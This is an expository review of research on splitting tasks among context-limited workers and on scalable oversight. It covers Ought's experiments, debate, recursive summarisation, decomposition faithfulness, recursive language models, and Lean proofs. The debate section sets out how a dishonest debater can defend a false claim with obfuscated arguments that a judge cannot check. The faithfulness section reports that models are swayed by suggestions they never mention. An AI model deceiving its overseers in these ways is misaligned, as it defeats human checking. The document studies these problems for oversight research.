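Some of the other mistakes were equally hard to fix with a quote. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The review had no sentence that could be quoted to show this gap in the argument. Judges could reject true claims for a similar reason. One review conveyed its approval of a film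 through a long paragraph about the indignities its heroine suffers, and no single sentence there gives much indication of whether the film is good. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the judges' 12 rejections of true claims.

Later experiments ran into the same difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which a single adviser, who might be arguing for a wrong answer, tried to persuade a human judge. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Judges generally do better when two models argue for opposite answers, but according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings come from experiments in which the judge could not read the source material. The paper calls this barrier artificial because in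 practice the usual problem is that judges lack expertise. However, an agent that has to work without seeing the rest of a project does face the problem of missing material.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A judge can be unable to decide even with help from an honest expert who has read everything, if the expert doesn't know where the wrong argument fails. *Debate update* (2020), by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes how this happened in debate experiments. In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Judges usually see the whole exchange, unlike in Ought's film-review experiment. The debaters and judges in the 2020 experiments were human, and the questions were physics problems.

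The researchers found fixes for several kinds of trickery. For example, dishonest debaters could use a vague term early on and decide later what it had meant, depending on which part of their argument was under attack. One solution was to ask a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the term's first use to explain what it meant. Withholding the rest of the debate was useful here because the teammate could not adjust the meaning to suit an argument they had not seen.

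They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example is the question of whether a certain very large number has any prime factors. The honest debater can prove that it does with a test that doesn't find the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims there are no prime factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are.

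Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Exactly one assertion is wrong, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which one is false, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

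An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. It may also be long, every step the judge checks will be correct, and the other side will insist there is an error somewhere. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for comparison had 20 to 30 steps, even though large parts were still missing. The honest debater may also have good reasons for confidence that don't fit into such an argument. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems can often tell that an approach is going wrong without being able to prove it to a layperson in small steps.

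As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so they were uncertain how often experts would fail. If experts often fail, Most Interesting Branch fails too, because the honest expert doesn't know which branch to pick. They thought iterated amplification had the same weakness. A planner may split a question into subquestions that the workers can't answer reliably, and the resulting tree can look as good as a correct one unless someone checks all of it.

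### What later theory has answered

Theorists have since found ways to avoid the problem for some kinds of argument. In a 2024 method called doubly-efficient debate, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check. This prevents obfuscation but gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the second debater express uncertainty. The first debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the second, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a subclaim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice gains little, because she can't find an estimate that is far off either.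 Bob can therefore win on average against a dishonest Alice without locating the flaw, using effort comparable to hers.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting many of their parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims only slightly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability because of an error in the main theorem, and published the revised version in July 2026.

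In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) presented a simpler method for the same class of arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If she is lying, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is a quarter of the papers she counted, so checking one of those at random gives Bob at least a one in four chance of catching her. Ten such checks would catch her about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the new method, Bob can instead show that Alice's argument is this sensitive to error, in which case she loses.

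The savings grow with the depth of the tree. A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If Alice claims two-thirds support at every level, checking a single path down the tree still catches a lie at least one time in 64, so about 300 such checks would catch it with 99 per cent probability. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

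Under Ought's weakest-link rule, an argument fails if any one of its steps does. Checking every step is easy when there are four, but there is no such shortcut for an argument with a thousand necessary steps, or for a research result that a single bug could invalidate. Scattered evidence is easier in this respect, since a conclusion supported by ten weak remarks can survive the loss of one. But the theorems start with arguments already split into subclaims and a rule for combining the answers. They don't show how to find the ten remarks, and their debaters, like Ought's experts, can look at everything.

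### From the experiments to Elicit

In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller hoped to have relatively conclusive evidence within about a year on whether factored evaluation could work for limited sets of questions. The film-review report also set out plans for deeper trees, longer texts and eventually whole collections of books. But Ought had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020). In a later comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai asked whether this had been the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and he could find nothing more recent.

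Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced Elicit, a tool that helped people make forecasts where there is too little data for a statistical model. At first, users did most of the work of breaking down questions and estimating probabilities, but Ought hoped language models would gradually take over. Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant and said "human work is too expensive" for that. It still described factored cognition and factored evaluation as "yet unproven".

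Ought gave a fuller account in August 2022, answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing a method. Ought could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, it couldn't easily tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have been a fairer test. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and Ought doubted that they would hold up in real use. With a product, it could pick tasks that people needed done.

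By then Elicit had become a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Stuhlmüller called it the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants, because it splits a question about the scientific literature into subtasks such as finding relevant papers, answering the question from each abstract and combining the answers. Ought later turned Elicit into an independent company, which raised $9 million in venture funding, according to Ought's *Updates*.

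## Language models as the context-limited workers

Ought could never fully control what its participants knew, but a language model begins each call with only its training and the text in its prompt, so an experimenter can state exactly what a worker knew about the task. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a way to organize such workers as a stack of frames. When a model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new frame, works only from the text in that frame, and passes back only the answer.

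Model calls are also cheap enough that a planner can make hundreds of them for one question. Experimenters can give the same model the same question with and without the surrounding material, whereas a person who has read the material can't then answer as if they hadn't. However, experimenters can't control what the model learned in training, so a worker given one page of a famous novel may recognise the book.

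### Summarising books passage by passage

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The models could take in 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The models summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and usually combined the results twice more to produce one summary of the book. Every subtask was to summarise some text, so no planner had to work out how to split the book.

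A worker saw its passage and as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit. The researchers found early on that these summaries helped. Showing the earlier text itself gave worse results, which they attributed to the model's short context window.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15 per cent got a 5, but on average its summaries were rated significantly worse than the human ones.

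Some mistakes came directly from the missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows this is an invitation to dance, but the worker saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A few more paragraphs would have prevented this mistake, but other losses are harder to fix. If a detail in chapter three of a mystery becomes important only at the end, the worker who summarises chapter three has no reason to keep it. Resentment between two characters may show in dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. Ought's judges had the same trouble with evidence scattered through a film review, which is far shorter than a novel.

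The summaries also tended to read like lists of events. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, a model trained only to imitate human examples introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves straight to American policy in the Middle East.

Mistakes could pass upwards unnoticed because, during training, people judged each intermediate summary against the text its worker had received rather than against the book. By that standard, a summary that repeated "her hand in marriage" from a lower summary was accurate. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the separate subtasks because errors from every level added up. Wu and colleagues wanted to let workers look back at the original text, but the models' context windows were too short.

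For the same reason, they had no summary by a model that had read the entire book, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the models and people came from splitting up the book and how much from GPT-3's limited ability.

### The same questions in one context and in several

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3. They took 300 questions from each of four sets, which covered elementary science, common misconceptions, and questions that require combining several facts, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore.

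The model answered each question in three ways. In the first, it reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions one after another, with the original question and all its earlier answers in its context. In the third, a planner wrote a list of subquestions and the model answered each in a fresh context. For example, the context for the subquestion about when Paramore formed did not mention The Shins, the other band in the original question. The planner could insert earlier answers into later subquestions, and a final call used all the subquestions and answers to choose an option.

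The researchers also measured faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes down is what led to its answer. In one test they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, which should often change the answer if the model relies on what it has written. In another, they put a suggested wrong answer in the user's message. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so if its accuracy fell, something other than the written reasoning had influenced its answer.

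| | Step-by-step reasoning, one context | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy, and answering them in separate contexts reduced it by another 3.8 percentage points. The model scored 79.7 per cent when it was given worked examples but answered directly, without any reasoning. Using subquestions in one context raised this by 5.9 points, and separating the contexts removed nearly two-thirds of that gain. On the elementary science questions, the model scored 85.7 per cent with separate contexts, below the 88.0 per cent it scored when answering directly. But each set had only 300 questions, so differences between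 the sets may be due to chance.

Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. The planner sometimes left out information a worker needed, then asked the same unanswerable question again, even though the researchers had repeatedly revised the planner's examples to prevent this. The order of planning also differed. A model working in a single context could choose each subquestion after answering the previous one, while the planner with separate workers started from a list and revised it. Part of the 3.8-point loss may therefore reflect worse planning.

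Separate contexts helped when the original question contained something misleading. When a worker is asked what year Paramore formed, its context doesn't include the user's wrong suggestion, so the suggestion can't influence its answer. Accuracy still fell by 9.2 points, probably because the planner and the final call used the original question.

These questions mostly test general knowledge and come with no document to read, and the workers kept everything they had learned in training. The separate contexts hid only a question of a sentence or two, its answer options and the other subquestions. A worker who can't see the rest of a code base is missing far more, so 3.8 points is a poor guide to how much isolation would reduce performance there.

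### Questions about scientific papers

Ought used models as workers in its research assistant, Elicit. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how they improved its answers to questions about papers, such as what placebo a clinical trial used. People did the planning. They ran the system on papers for which they already had the correct answers, found the subtask that had failed, rewrote it and ran the system again.

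In the original version, a ranking model picked one paragraph, and the worker saw only that paragraph, the paper's title and the question. The worker described the placebo correctly in 5 of 20 trials. For a trial of vitamin C, for example, the ranking model picked a paragraph that compared results for the vitamin C and placebo groups, but a different paragraph explained that the placebo was a 5 per cent dextrose solution. In the final version, workers compared paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, and another worker saw several of these together and described the placebo correctly in 13 of 20 trials.

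Reppert and colleagues also tried putting as much of the paper as possible into a single prompt, which gave 6 correct descriptions out of 20. This was a weak test of full context because the prompt and answer together were limited to 4,096 tokens, too few for most papers. Current models can read the whole paper at once. The study also shows how easily a decomposition can get too much credit. Asking workers about each paragraph separately raised accuracy on whether a trial used a placebo at all from 71 to 98 per cent, but a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94 per cent.

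On questions about how well participants had kept to their treatment, the original version scored 53 per cent. In 51 of its 64 errors, the worker answered that the paper did not mention this when it did. In all 51 cases, the paragraph given to the worker did not contain the answer, so these errors came from how paragraphs were selected. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the score rose to 77 per cent, and better selection could not fix the remaining errors.

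They tried two additions to a version that selected several paragraphs more carefully and scored 61 per cent. The first was background from earlier in the paper, which a model inserted in square brackets to make each paragraph self-contained. This raised workers' accuracy in identifying which experiments a paper reported from 55 to 65 per cent, but lowered their accuracy on how well participants kept to their treatment from 61 to 54 per cent. Statements about adherence to treatment were mostly self-contained already, and the extra text was a distraction.

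The second addition was a handful of worked examples from other papers, which raised the same two scores to 70 per cent each. The examples showed the worker what sort of answer the researchers wanted, which it had not understood before, without giving it any more of the paper in question. Without them, a worker might report that participants complied well with a food supplement and leave out their average daily intake of 400 kilocalories. The approach also worked on 100 questions about language-processing papers, where careful selection raised accuracy from 38 to 55 per cent and worked examples raised it to 69.

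These were all reading tasks. The workers extracted what other people had found and did not have to decide what to investigate or work out why an experiment had failed.

### Passing results from one worker to the next

By 2025, models could also do the planning. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B as planner, worker and combiner in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025). They told the planner that its workers would see neither the original problem nor the other subproblems, so each subproblem's description had to contain all the necessary instructions and data. A worker could split its own subproblem in the same way.

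Their first task was to take a given letter, such as the third, from every word in a list and join the letters. This splits into independent pieces, because each worker can process part of the list. The second was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list. Here the planner could label one subproblem P-1 and write another as "Reverse the following list: {P-1}". The software inserted the first answer before the second worker saw its task. The second worker therefore received a list of numbers with no indication that they were word lengths.

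Dependencies let a planner split a procedure's steps among workers when one step needs the result of another. How much they improve accuracy is unclear, because Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues did not run the same task with and without them. Workers can also reverse a list of word lengths without dependencies, if each handles part of the list and the combiner joins the parts in reverse order.

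The researchers compared splitting a problem with solving the whole problem in one context several times, so that both approaches used a similar amount of computation. The undivided approach did better on shorter lists. With general examples in the prompts, splitting began to do better at between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between 5 and 7 words on the reversal task.

Their formula for overall accuracy explains why. If nobody corrects any mistakes along the way, then

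P(correct) = P(good split) × P(good merge) × P(piece 1 correct) × … × P(piece w correct)

Suppose a model solves a problem directly 60 per cent of the time, splits it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and merges the answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. With four pieces that workers each get right 90 per cent of the time, overall accuracy is 59 per cent, slightly worse than not splitting. If workers get each piece right 95 per cent of the time, overall accuracy is 74 per cent. Splitting can help only if every piece is easier than the whole problem, and if splitting and merging together are easier than solving the problem directly.

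The combiner could sometimes repair mistakes. When the planner wrote a label in the wrong format, a worker might receive "Reverse the following list:" with nothing after it. The worker could not solve this because its context did not include the list. The combiner was given the larger problem and the descriptions of all its pieces, so it could detect that the list was missing and solve the problem itself.

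The workers were also less isolated than the planner's instructions suggest. To split up a list, the planner had to copy the original instruction word for word to every worker, so each worker received the complete procedure and lacked only the rest of the data. Splitting a task this way would not help a laboratory hide a procedure.

Both tasks are simple calculations on lists. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, don't split readily.

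### Planners that do not read the text

Christiano and colleagues had hoped that a planner could answer a question about a hundred-page document without reading it all. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built something close to this in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the planner receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening. It then writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls. The planner receives only a shortened version of what the code prints, so most of the text never enters its context.

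Each worker could take about 500,000 characters, over a thousand times the limit that Ought had favoured, and the researchers encouraged the planner to give workers large pieces. In the examples they gave the planner, it sends each worker the question and part of the text. The workers therefore often knew the goal but lacked the rest of the material.

In the main tests, GPT-5 was the planner and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did the subtasks. The researchers also ran the planner without workers, which separates the benefit of delegating from the benefit of searching the text with code. Scores are out of 100.

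| | Questions about a code base | Questions across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding pairs of entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of input, in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 given the text directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Planner with code, no workers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Planner with workers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
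| Up to three levels of workers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first two columns, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the planner's context. GPT-5 scored zero across the 1,000 documents because they did not fit in its context window. Adding workers to this setup raised the scores by only three or four points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file, did slightly better, scoring 64 and 94.

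Workers made a real difference in the other two columns. The input there is a list of thousands of questions. The system has to decide whether each one asks for a number, a place, a person or something else, and then count them or find all pairs of users whose questions meet some condition. A planner without workers had to guess the labels from keywords. A worker can label a question such as "How far is it to the moon?" separately from the others, without knowing what the labels are for, and a program can then do the counting.

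Delegation could also hurt performance. When Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, was both planner and worker, adding workers lowered the score on the code base from 66 to 56, and using three levels of workers lowered it to 44. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results at greater depth to programming mistakes, which each extra level of calls could repeat.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on long chains of reasoning, using problems whose later parts depend on the answers to earlier ones. This time both the planner and the undivided model were GPT-5.2. In some runs the planner received detailed advice on splitting. It had to copy each subquestion word for word, add the answers it depended on, and check every result before using it. The worker never saw the overall problem. They gave similar advice to the undivided model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

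| | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One context | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| One context, with advice | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| With workers | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| With workers and advice | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Separate contexts with advice did far better overall than one context with similar advice, the opposite of what Radhakrishnan and colleagues found on short questions. In a long chain of reasoning, a single context fills up with half-finished work, and the model can lose track of earlier results or carry a wrong sign forward. A worker that sees only one subquestion and two verified numbers avoids these problems. On maths, however, one context with advice solved 37 per cent of the problems, compared with 32 per cent for the planner and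 workers with advice. Without advice, the planner and workers solved only 5.6 per cent, perhaps because the planner tried to do the reasoning itself, which the advice repeatedly warns against.

This comparison is less controlled than the one on short questions, because only the planner with workers could run code. Running code may explain much of the gain in chess, where the planner with workers reached 93 per cent without any advice. The problems also suited delegation, because many already contained subquestions that the planner could copy word for word. For these, it had to work out which answers each subquestion needed, but it did not have to think of the subquestions itself.

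## Fixed procedures and formal proofs: tasks that split cleanly

Splitting a task into many pieces works only if nearly every piece is correct or something reliably catches the mistakes. Puzzles with a known procedure and mathematical proofs written in a language a computer can check both meet this condition at a scale far beyond anything Ought attempted.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Leading models in 2025 could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks (up to 63 moves) but failed almost completely on taller stacks.

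In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with no errors in the final solution. Their system, MAKER, used a separate model call for each move. Each worker received the current position and wrote the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next worker. The workers were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and had no tools.

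Individual workers made an error on around one move in a thousand, so a single chain of workers would have gone wrong about a thousand times. To prevent this, several workers chose each move independently, and MAKER accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each worker is right with probability p, and that all the wrong workers give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so these are the odds of accepting the right move. For a task with s moves,

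P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table shows the results for 20 disks if workers are right 99 per cent of the time, a lower rate than that of the real workers.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
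| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. MAKER used a lead of three votes, which gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a perfect solution if workers are right 99.9 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but voting fails if something about a position misleads most of them. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that workers who wrote very long answers had often become confused, and that about 10 per cent of answers over 700 tokens were wrong. MAKER therefore discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked another worker. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, but discarding them left fewer moves on which the first two workers were both wrong.

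One move still took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, workers read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so they mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

### Why each worker made only one move

The researchers also calculated what would happen if each worker made m moves instead of one. The expected cost is roughly proportional to

s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1))

The 2p − 1 is how far the right answer pulls ahead with each vote, on average. The other term in the denominator, p^(m − 1), matters more. Two answers count as the same only if all m moves match. If the main rival to the right answer is a sequence with one particular mistake, a worker produces one or the other with probability p^(m − 1), and every other answer is a wasted vote. Longer answers take more computation, but the task needs proportionally fewer of them, so the two effects cancel out.

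If workers get 99 per cent of moves right, giving each worker ten moves instead of one raises the cost of the solution by only 9 per cent. Giving each a hundred moves multiplies the cost by 2.7, and a thousand moves multiplies it by nearly 23,000. Because there are fewer decisions to make when each worker handles more moves, a slightly smaller lead would be enough, but this barely offsets the increase.

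This is an argument against asking a worker for many decisions at once, not against showing it a lot of material. It also depends on comparing whole answers. If a program could check each move against the procedure, a worker could write a hundred moves and the planner could keep every move before the first mistake.

### The whole method was in every prompt

Each worker's prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, its goal, a complete solution for three disks, the positions of all 20 disks and the previous move. It also contained the full solving procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (from the third peg back to the first). If it did, the worker should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

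This is very little context for one step of a million-step task. The worker didn't need to see any earlier moves or the other workers' reasoning. But the prompt also contained the full procedure, so anyone with just one of the prompts could solve the puzzle for any even number of disks.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow steps could make AI systems safer, because each worker would have a strictly limited view of the world and collusion would be harder. In their own experiment, each worker had a narrow job but knew exactly what it was for.

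A planner could have shown each worker only half of the procedure. Its two parts alternate, so software could have asked half the workers to move the smallest disk clockwise and the other half to make the only legal move with another disk. The researchers had no reason to hide a well-known procedure, but the example shows that the smallest convenient prompt may still contain more than a worker needs.

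### Following a plan and finding one

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is coming up with ideas, plans and strategies, from execution, which is carrying them out. To test execution alone, they gave every worker the strategy. Models most often suggested this same strategy when asked to solve the puzzle without being given one, so finding it was not difficult.

In a smaller experiment, models did the splitting themselves. A worker could break a problem into two simpler ones and describe how to combine the answers, and other workers voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the test problems multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. Models working alone did worse on both. However, schoolchildren learn how to break up a long multiplication, so this is only a modest test of insight.

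Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how many important problems can be split into steps this small. A decomposition always exists in principle, because a model's own computation consists of simple operations on a chip. Stuhlmüller made a similar point in 2018 about trees of question-answering workers. But nobody could plan a project at the level of individual chip operations. The researchers left open whether some important problems have no useful decomposition into steps of intermediate size, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

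### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

Towers of Hanoi is unusually regular because each move is about as hard as any other. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces have to swap sides on a narrow board. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than a million for the sizes they tested. They again put the full strategy in every prompt and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead.

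The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle. In the last column, workers also predicted several moves ahead.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One move per worker, with voting | With moves predicted ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The workers made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. They usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example leaving out one piece from a long row of identical red pieces. Voting makes this worse. If 60 per cent of workers give the same wrong answer, the right one wins only 23 per cent of the time when an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and less than 2 per cent of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

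Pushkin and Abbé reduced these errors by giving workers longer stretches of the puzzle. When workers disagreed about a move, other workers predicted eight moves in a row, starting either from the current position or from the one before it. The system discarded predictions that contradicted moves it had already accepted and counted the rest as votes on the disputed move. This used about four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. In a separate test with GPT-5.2, workers got the hardest move of one puzzle right half the time when they started at that move, and every time when they started two moves earlier.

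The workers who started earlier had no extra information about the goal or the strategy, but they had worked up to the difficult position instead of starting from it. A planner might therefore improve results just by making each subtask slightly larger. Pushkin and Abbé also suspected that a clearer format, with numbered pieces or squares, would prevent many of the mistakes, but they did not test this.

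Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, found a similar pattern in a small test on a more ordinary task. Workers decided how value-added tax applied to 40 invented sales, most of them across borders. They had to classify the goods, work out which country's tax applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the seller or the customer had to account for the tax. One worker doing all five steps was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for five workers doing one step each and 83 per cent for each of two intermediate arrangements.

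The first mistake tended to be about which country's tax applied when there was one worker, and in the final decision, which depends on all the earlier ones, when there were five. But the intermediate arrangements beat five workers by less than the margin Santos had set in advance, so this is only weak evidence that a moderate split is best. The evidence also comes from a task with complete rules, for which a conventional program can work out every answer.

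### Proving one lemma at a time

Mathematical proofs have no fixed procedure, but mathematicians routinely split them into lemmas, smaller results that together imply the main theorem. Once someone proves a lemma, others can use it without reading the proof. The usual difficulty is trusting the lemma, since a subtle mistake in it can invalidate everything that depends on it.

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, largely removes this difficulty. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows. A planner can therefore give a lemma to a stranger or an unreliable model and accept any proof that passes this check.

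Large Lean projects often organise work with a blueprint, a diagram of the definitions and lemmas that shows how they depend on each other and which ones Lean has already checked. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) gives the example of a project by Terence Tao and others to translate a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean. Many people contributed, including non-experts who could prove individual lemmas without having the whole argument in mind. This is much the kind of cooperation Ought had hoped for, although the mathematicians already had a complete proof when they drew up the blueprint.

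Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Goedel-Architect*. A planner receives a theorem written in Lean and produces a blueprint. A separate worker then tries to prove each lemma. The worker sees only that lemma, along with the definitions and earlier lemmas the planner listed for it, but it can use Lean and search a library of known results. If some lemmas remain unproved, the planner revises the blueprint and workers try again.

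The system used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and proved 508 of 672 problems (75.6 per cent) from the Putnam competition for university students. It proved only 200 of these from its first blueprints, and the rest took up to 16 rounds of revision. The entire run cost $294.

Chung and colleagues also tested the same model without dividing the work. On 200 of the problems, a single agent with the same tools solved 54.5 per cent in up to 32 attempts, while the planner and workers solved 76 per cent within eight rounds of revision. Some of the gain may come from revision rather than splitting, because the planner learned from each failed round. On easier school-level problems, the single agent already solved 97.1 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

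A worker who sees only one lemma can also discover that the plan is wrong. On 292 of the 672 problems, workers proved that at least one of the planner's lemmas was false. One lemma claimed that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary digits. That is true of binary as people usually write it, but Lean's library lists the digits in reverse, so the zero belongs at the start. The worker found that the claim fails for 5, and the planner corrected this lemma and others that relied on it. In the longest Relay chain, by contrast, a one-line bug survived 41 turns even though every player could see the whole program.

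### Who chose the lemmas

Finding lemmas that were both true and useful still usually required knowing the whole proof. Chung and colleagues studied nine problems that their system could not solve from the formal statement alone in 4 to 12 runs on each. When they gave the planner a proof in ordinary language, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved all nine with the same workers and number of rounds. The obstacle had been finding the structure of the argument, which the planner now got from Gemini's complete proof.

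*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise started from existing proofs. A collection of AI-generated research results that OpenAI published in October 2026 included 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 of which lacked a complete Lean proof. Turing Agent completed three of these, one of which took about a hundred auxiliary claims. Besides translating the proofs into Lean, the system had to reconstruct missing arguments, and it sometimes chose a different route. For example, where the original proof used the larger of two numbers A and B, an agent might use A + B + 1, which is also large enough and makes the later steps easier to check.

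Turing Agent also checks the split itself. Before the planner can hand out a set of smaller claims, it has to prove in Lean that together they imply the larger one. In most systems, a mistake at this stage is hard to notice. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a question about an earl's paternal grandmother, where a weak planner began by asking for his mother instead of his father. The worker could not then find the right person, however accurately it searched. Lean would reject such a split immediately, because facts about someone's mother don't establish who his father's mother was.

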